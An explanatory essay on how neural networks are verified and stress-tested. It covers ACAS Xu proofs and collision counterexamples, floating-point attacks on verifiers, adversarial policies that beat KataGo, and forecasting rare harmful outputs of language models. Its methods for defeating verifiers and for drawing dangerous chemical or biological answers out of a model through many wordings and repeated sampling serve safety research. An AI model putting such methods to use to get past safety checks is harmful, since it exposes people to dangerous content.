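ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft comes near, it tells the drone to keep its course or to turn. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. An early prototype with 45 small networks used less than 3 megabytes.

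Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that simulations cannot rule out faults, because a network's inputs vary continuously and a fault may lie between the tested points. Their program, also called Reluplex, either proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set or finds an input that violates it.

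Each network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

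Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write many requirements as inequalities. For example, suppose the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone flies at 980 or more. Then "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This requirement sets a condition on the outputs for every point in a five-dimensional box of inputs. A grid with 100 values per input would test 10 billion of those points and still leave gaps between them.

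### Splitting a network into linear cases

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is *on* and outputs z; otherwise it is *off* and outputs 0. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function of its inputs. Linear programming, a fast, standard technique, can then determine whether any input in the box violates the requirement. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver can't check them one at a time. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases.

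They illustrate their method with a network of two units. It has one input, x, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose we ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input, then repairs one conflict at a time:

1. Set every value to 0. The output is too low, so raise y to 0.5.
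2. Since y must equal h₁ + h₂, raise h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit can only output 0.5 if its input z₁ is 0.5, so raise z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ equals x, raise x to 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should.

All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver found it without checking the on and off cases of each unit separately.

A proof usually takes more work. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an x in this range with y above 1. If it repairs the same unit repeatedly (five times, in the ACAS Xu experiments), it splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit on and one with it off. With the first unit on, x is positive, so −x is negative and the second unit is off. The output is then x, which is at most 1. With the first unit off, x is zero or negative and the output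 is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

In this example, one split determined the state of both units. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others.

### Why simple bounds become loose

The solver needs bounds on a unit's input to tell whether the unit must be on or off. The simplest way to get them is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. If x is between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

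The true maximum is 1. The calculation overestimates it because it treats the two units as independent. In fact, h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is −1, so no input can make both equal 1.

The gap can grow with depth. Suppose we subtract 0.5 from y and feed the result into another pair of units that takes the absolute value. The true maximum is then 0.5. Interval arithmetic starts from a range of −0.5 to 1.5, adds 1.5 for one unit and 0.5 for the other, and gets 2 again. If every later layer also subtracts half the previous true maximum and takes the absolute value, the true maximum halves each time while the interval bound stays at 2. After six layers, the depth of the ACAS Xu networks, the bound is 64 times the true maximum.

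Splitting tightens the bounds. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0, and interval arithmetic gives the correct maximum of 1 for the original network. Many later verifiers also replace the intervals with straight-line bounds written in terms of x. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels, which shows that y is at most 1 without any splitting. In larger networks, straight-line bounds also become too loose, so these verifiers still have to split the harder problems.

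### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, each on one or more of the 45 networks. Every property applies to stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, which the table abbreviates. The times exclude runs that reached the time limit.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
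| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
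| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

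Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. On eight simpler problems, the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the requirement rather than in the network. Property 2 was false for 35 networks because they tend to repeat the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable. But the counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error, because the network disagreed with the original table on that input. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

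Computing time depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. Reluplex reached no answer on property 7, which covers nearly the full range of all five inputs. Katz and colleagues also checked whether the advice stayed the same when every input could shift slightly from a chosen starting point. From one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds for shifts of up to 0.01 but four hours for shifts of up to 0.1.

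### Correct advice can still lead to a collision

All ten properties concern a single run of a network. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the drone's heading by only 3 degrees per second. The network can therefore satisfy the property when no advice would help. To show that the system prevents collisions, engineers have to prove a *closed-loop* property, which covers the whole encounter, including how the aircraft move after each piece of advice.

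Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the system's full *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is specified to work. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A real system would face worse conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

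Bak and Tran's method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to find the earlier situations in which the system's advice would have led there. If this search reaches two aircraft that are still out of range of each other, the system can steer the drone from a normal start into a collision. If it runs out of earlier situations for every group, the rounded system is safe.

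The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the drone was too slow to get out of the way after the intruder came within range. In another, the system commanded a turn back into the intruder's path when the drone was already moving away from it.

A 32-minute proof showed that the rounded system is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks, because their advice may change between grid points. In the range from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the original system allowed a collision when the drone flew at 964.1 feet per second.

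Bak and Tran also tried random testing under the same favourable assumptions, drawing starting conditions uniformly from the operational domain. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so a single batch would contain no collisions about 93% of the time. In the 150 million simulations of the second case, the fastest drone in a collision flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 that the backward search found.

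The earlier simulations sampled realistic manoeuvres and included sensor noise. According to Bak and Tran, those simulations gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a near mid-air collision, but didn't show whether the noise or the system was the cause. The backward search found collisions even with perfect sensors, so the system can cause them without any noise. Neither that search nor Bak and Tran's random tests give the probability of such encounters in use, because the search doesn't measure how often they occur and the tests sampled uniformly rather than from the distribution of real encounters. Engineers also judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that comparison and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

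### Rounding errors can break a proof

A mathematical proof usually assumes exact numbers. Computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network may therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware, and a verifier that ignores this may prove a property that the running network does not have.

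Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this difference in small image classifiers. They started with images for which a verifier, MIPVerify, had proved that no change within the perturbation set could alter the label. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove this, found the altered version closest to an error, and added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixel values. They tried 64 images with five ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases the network gave the wrong label to an image within the perturbation set, although the verifier had ruled this out.

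The attack needs a picture on the very edge of what the verifier can prove, so a random photograph is unlikely to cause such an error, but an attacker can choose the picture. The problem is worse if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which a different verifier, CROWN, gave a false guarantee. They warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger perturbation set does not reliably fix this. Better options are a verifier that accounts for the rounding in the actual software, or a network whose numbers are coarse enough that rounding errors disappear.

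Reluplex has this weakness too. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct proof. Jia and Rinard did not test the ACAS Xu proofs.

### How far verification reaches now

Developers of verifiers have compared their programs every year since 2020 in the competition VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty matters because verifiers can have bugs too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13. The program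 α,β-CROWN won both times. It uses graphics processors to calculate straight-line bounds and splits a problem when the bounds are too loose. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write it in two months.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks, and these examples give an idea of their range:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
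| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | The flight remains stable |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right in a stated range of situations |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if pixel values shift by up to 1/255 |
| Power-grid models | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Voltages and power flows stay close to their limits or within them |
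| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small changes |
| VGGNet-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all pixels change |

Tools had six hours in total for 186 ACAS Xu tasks, compared with the ten days that Reluplex took. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do, because some of the tasks on the largest network involve changes to a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny versions of a common modern design, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

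The share of competition tasks that a tool solves is also hard to interpret, because proposers select the tasks for difficulty. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, they removed pictures that a basic verifier could handle. Results on Jia and Rinard's networks, which were trained to resist attacks, are a more natural measure. MIPVerify proved that 94.63% of handwritten digits kept the correct label under shifts of up to 0.1. For CIFAR-10 photographs the share was 44.73%, even though the shifts were smaller, at most 2/255.

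The 2026 organisers also changed the rules to deal with rounding. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases will still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

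### The case for proof, and the problem of writing the requirement

Advocates of verification argue that a safety-critical system needs evidence about every input it could receive, including those nobody thought to test. A proof covers every input in a stated set, so it remains valid if the operating distribution changes or an opponent chooses the inputs, provided they stay within that set. It also doesn't require the billions of error-free trials that random testing would need to show a failure rate low enough for aviation. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a network for predicting the wear of aircraft parts to VNN-COMP, sees such checks as a way to show regulators that a network has no unintended functions. Even a failed proof can be useful, because the counterexample gives engineers a specific error to correct.

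These arguments are convincing for ACAS Xu, where "intruder ahead and approaching" has a precise numerical meaning, but they are much weaker for a network that processes photographs. For example, to prove that a driverless car's network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one, the verifier needs a formula that determines from the pixel values alone which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that formula, which is why developers train a network on examples instead.

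Researchers therefore prove instead that a particular photograph of a pedestrian keeps its label under every change in a perturbation set. This statement is precise but covers only images almost identical to that photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step, many pixels will change by far more than the set allows. *Science of Safe AI* notes that such sets also leave out changes that occur in practice, such as rain, fog or objects people have altered.

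Proving the property for many pictures doesn't remove the need for statistics. MIPVerify's 44.73% combines a worst-case guarantee around each picture with an average over a sample. Applying that figure to the pictures a system will process in use requires the same assumptions as random testing, including that the sample comes from the operating distribution. A picture outside the sample has no guarantee until someone runs the verifier on it and knows the correct label.

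One way to get closer to the real requirement is to verify the network together with a second network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP task, the generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image from which the first network estimates the distance. The verifier can try to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for every combination of the five inputs in a small range. Another task uses the same idea for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. This makes the requirement a formula over a few physical quantities again, as in ACAS Xu. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and only testing can show whether these include everything a real camera would see.

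## Go programs: superhuman on average, beaten by an opponent who searches

The requirement for a Go program is easy to state because the rules decide who has won. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can prove that a program always plays well enough to win. Developers instead judge programs by their results against other players, and by that measure the best ones are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo, one of these superhuman programs, in 97% of games.

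In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills all the liberties of an enemy group captures it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore moves and replies. The number of *visits* is roughly the number of positions the search evaluates before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits. It learned by playing about 57 million games against itself, a method called *self-play*.

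### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a much smaller network to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy. The attacker faced a different network, so whenever its search reached a position where KataGo would move next, it ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the resulting probabilities. The attacker trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

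An untrained network would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength and learned little. The attacker therefore started against an early, weak version that played without search. Once the attacker won more than half of its games, it moved on to a stronger version. After the attacker reached the latest network, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attack led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of these games after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. In one sample of games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5% after its last move before passing, but it won 1.2% of them.

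Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule also prevented KataGo from passing in some positions where passing is the right choice because whichever player moves first in a corner loses stones there. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version, they found a different and much stronger attack.

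### The weakness in circular groups

The second attacker starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encircles the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might find the moves that save the ring.

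KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group from stone to stone. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the ring itself is the problem. They broke a ring by changing one or two stones, while keeping the best moves and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

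The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these games against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo and under 2% as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

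Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available on the KGS Go server at the time. Someone outside the team had built it from KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack also worked for Pelrine against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

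### A win rate belongs to a pair of players

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. There were also theoretical reasons to expect few weaknesses. Self-play resembles adversarial training, because each player looks for the other's mistakes, and idealised versions provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

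Self-play in practice covers only the positions that KataGo reaches against itself. The probability of a particular sequence of moves is a product with one factor for each move:

P(sequence) = [product of A's move probabilities] × [product of B's move probabilities]

Suppose a trap needs 20 particular moves from the opponent, and KataGo itself would choose each of them 1% of the time. In self-play, the probability of that sequence is at most 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. Against an opponent who always plays those moves, the probability depends only on KataGo's replies. A sequence that almost certainly wouldn't occur in 57 million self-play games can then occur in nearly every game, even though KataGo hasn't changed.

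The number of self-play games therefore gives no protection against an opponent who searches for weaknesses. If none of the 57 million games had ended with the capture of a ring, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 19 million on the frequency of such endings. That bound would apply to games between copies of KataGo, but not to games against someone trying to build a ring.

Ratings have the same limitation. The Elo system gives each player one number, and a player who is D points ahead should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of games. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits. The best human's rating was 3,845 at the time, so KataGo should win about 98% of games between them. They estimated the effect of search using ratings from games between versions of KataGo, which all share the weakness.

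A single Elo rating can't describe the attacker, because Elo ratings work only if a player who beats strong players also tends to beat weaker ones. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put it above 5,100. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play it on KGS, it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which put it at some disadvantage, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

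Once we fix both players and their settings, the win rate is an ordinary probability, and random testing measures it well. The attacker's 973 wins in 1,000 games give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 96% to 98%. But KataGo's failure rate in use depends on whom it plays:

failure rate = Σ q(A) · w(A)

Here w(A) is the probability that opponent A beats KataGo, and q(A) is the share of games in which A is the opponent. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's failure rate is 97% if every game is against the attacker, but about 0.1% if only one game in 1,000 is and KataGo wins all the others. Because q doesn't depend on KataGo, the program has no failure rate until someone specifies how often it plays each opponent. The same is true of a fixed image classifier whose inputs an attacker can choose, or a military system whose enemy can adapt.

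Measuring KataGo's worst case over all possible opponents isn't helpful. No program can play perfectly in a game this complex, so some opponent must be able to beat KataGo. Even a copy of KataGo wins half the time. The tester therefore has to restrict the set of opponents, much as a perturbation set restricts the changes to an image.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such restrictions. One is to consider only opponents that take little computation to train compared with the program they attack. The other is to count only mistakes that an ordinary human player would have avoided. KataGo failed by both standards.

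### Three defences and their fresh attackers

Tseng and colleagues tested whether developers could remove the weakness. They used the same attack method as Wang and colleagues, but trained new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developer, Wu, had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, which he had picked out and edited by hand. He later added positions that players had found online, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues used two new attacks against the strongest network from the end of 2023. One again captured rings. The other, which they call the "gift" attack, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which it could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks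 to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network by capturing larger, oblong rings.

The second defence had nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With 256 search visits per move, it soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained on. At the end, they trained the attacker for longer than in earlier rounds. They also trained a separate "atari" attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo.

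The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won most games even at 65,536 visits.

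| Defended program | New attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Rings | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from the contest | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
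| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Rings | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had little training, while the attacker's total includes all its earlier training against KataGo. The attacker's additional training against the transformer used less computation than the transformer's own training.

The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only faces a copy of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions. They can't rule out that deep learning in general is the cause, or that a much deeper transformer would do better.

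The nine-round defence also weakened KataGo against its undefended 2022 network, which beat the defended version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The defended version beats the original attacker, and the original attacker beats the 2022 network, so the three players can't be ranked by who beats whom.

### Repairing one weakness at a time

Each repair worked against the attack it was meant for. In May 2023, after five months of Wu's training, KataGo played 400 games with search against the original attacker and won them all. By the rule of three, its failure rate against that opponent was below 0.75%. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, this time against the defended networks. The attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The 400 wins against the original attacker were therefore poor evidence that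 the repair had removed the weakness. Most published defences for image classifiers also failed when someone designed a new attack for them.

How much a repair helps depends on how many weaknesses remain. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo's concepts might be almost right, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone can always train a new attacker, however many the developer fixes.

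The results so far favour the second possibility, at least for rings. To a person, the rings in the different attacks are nearly the same problem, with the same easy solution, but the networks trained on many examples and still failed on new variants. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI, suggested that rings are so rare in self-play that the network never learns them well, which leaves many separate flaws. On this account, each attacker happens to find and exploit only one or two, so the attacks a tester has found give little idea of how many flaws remain.

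Repairs increased the computation needed for attacks. Against the undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits, about 1,200 days on one graphics processor were enough for a 94% win rate. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 days. They thought that much more training of this kind might make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical. Later results make this look less likely. The May 2024 network had more than three times as many months of such training, and an attacker with 9% of its computation still won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

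Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took far less computation than finding new ones. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. A faster way to generate varied attacks would therefore help the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an opponent before it can look for situations where a game-playing program does badly. Making programs learn more from each attack would also help, but none of the three defences achieved this.

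A developer who wants to know whether a repair worked should therefore train a new attacker against the repaired program and report how much compute the training took. That amount is only an upper limit on what an attacker would need, because a better method might find a weakness with less.

### Unusual access and deeper search

One objection to these results is that few attackers have this much access. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, play a million games against it and count on it not changing. The operator of a private program could limit the number of games, watch for suspicious play and update the network.

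Access mattered a great deal for the trained attacker. Against programs it had never trained on, it won only 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, far below the 97% it won against the program it trained on. Still, both programs were playing at a level where even the best humans almost never win. Pelrine didn't need access to JBXKata005's network, and other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, which is closed-source. Once the weakness had been found through unusual access to one program, people only had to know the idea to use it against others. Developers have full access to their own programs, so they can run such a search before an attacker does.

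Another objection is that KataGo simply needs to search more, and more search does help. The atari attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues also took ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had chosen a wrong move and lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them.

Against the strongest attackers, the improvement was much smaller. Increasing the program's search from 4,096 visits per move to 10 million, about 2,400 times as much, reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at 58% a superhuman program would still lose most of its games to this attacker. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

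These win rates may also understate the weakness, because the attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching. The attacker lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues let the attacker simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions.

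Attackers can also adapt to deeper search. Those trained against more visits set their traps earlier, so KataGo's last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five.

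## Language models: rare outputs across millions of uses

Finding KataGo's weakness took a deliberate search, but people run into the rare errors of language models without searching, because they use these models so much. A language model takes a text, the *query*, and writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

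Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in 10 million per query. 100 million queries would produce about ten such outputs on average, and the probability of at least one is 99.995%. A test of 10,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which still allows 30,000 harmful outputs in 100 million queries. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million queries without a harmful output, and someone would have to check every answer.

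### Many wordings and many answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible token at each position in its reply. It usually draws the next token at random from these probabilities, so the same query can get a different answer each time. At a setting called temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that a safety-critical system needs to be consistent as well as accurate, meaning that the same input should always give the same output. Mary Cummings, a defence analyst whom Carchidi cites, thinks generative models meet neither requirement and should have no part in controlling weapons.

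Jones and colleagues measured inconsistency with a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. They found that many queries have an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may therefore still answer it occasionally.

The wording of a query also affects its elicitation probability. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries that all sought the same information. The highest elicitation probability rose as they included more of these queries.

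A test that runs each query once can't separate random variation between runs from variation between wordings. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on 1% of runs, whatever the wording. Another gives one every time for 1% of wordings and never for the rest. In a test of 1,000 wordings, we would expect about ten harmful answers from either model. But a user who submits one query 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model. With the second model, 99% of wordings would never produce one, however often the user repeated them. A tester has to run the same queries repeatedly to tell the two models apart.

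Jones and colleagues use three measures of risk for a deployment with n queries:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

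The total risk across many queries can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million independent queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

### From a small test to a forecast

The forecast starts from a sample of m queries and estimates the worst-query risk for a much larger number, n:

1. Draw m queries from the distribution expected in use.
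2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each one. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, one pass through the network is enough, because the model calculates the probability of each token and the product is the probability of the sentence. For a broader behaviour, sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Rank the scores. The highest marks the top 1/m of queries, the second highest the top 2/m, and so on. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of this fraction on the other axis.
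5. Extend the line to the top 1/n of queries, and convert the score there back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The conversion spreads out the interesting probabilities, many of which are crowded near 0. A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 90% becomes 2.25. Since every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, extending the line cannot produce an impossible forecast such as 130%.

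### Why the tail might be a straight line

The fourth step relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take the largest of N independent draws from one distribution, and let N grow. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a fixed shape after suitable shifting and rescaling, it must belong to the family

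G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the location, σ is the scale and ξ determines the shape. When ξ is positive, very large values are relatively common (the Fréchet type). When ξ is negative, no draw can exceed a fixed maximum (the Weibull type). When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), the *Gumbel* distribution.

For example, suppose each of N independent draws exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The largest is below ln N + t only if all of them are, which has probability (1 − e^(−t)/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−t)), which is a Gumbel distribution. For large N, the distribution of the maximum therefore shifts up with ln N but keeps nearly the same shape.

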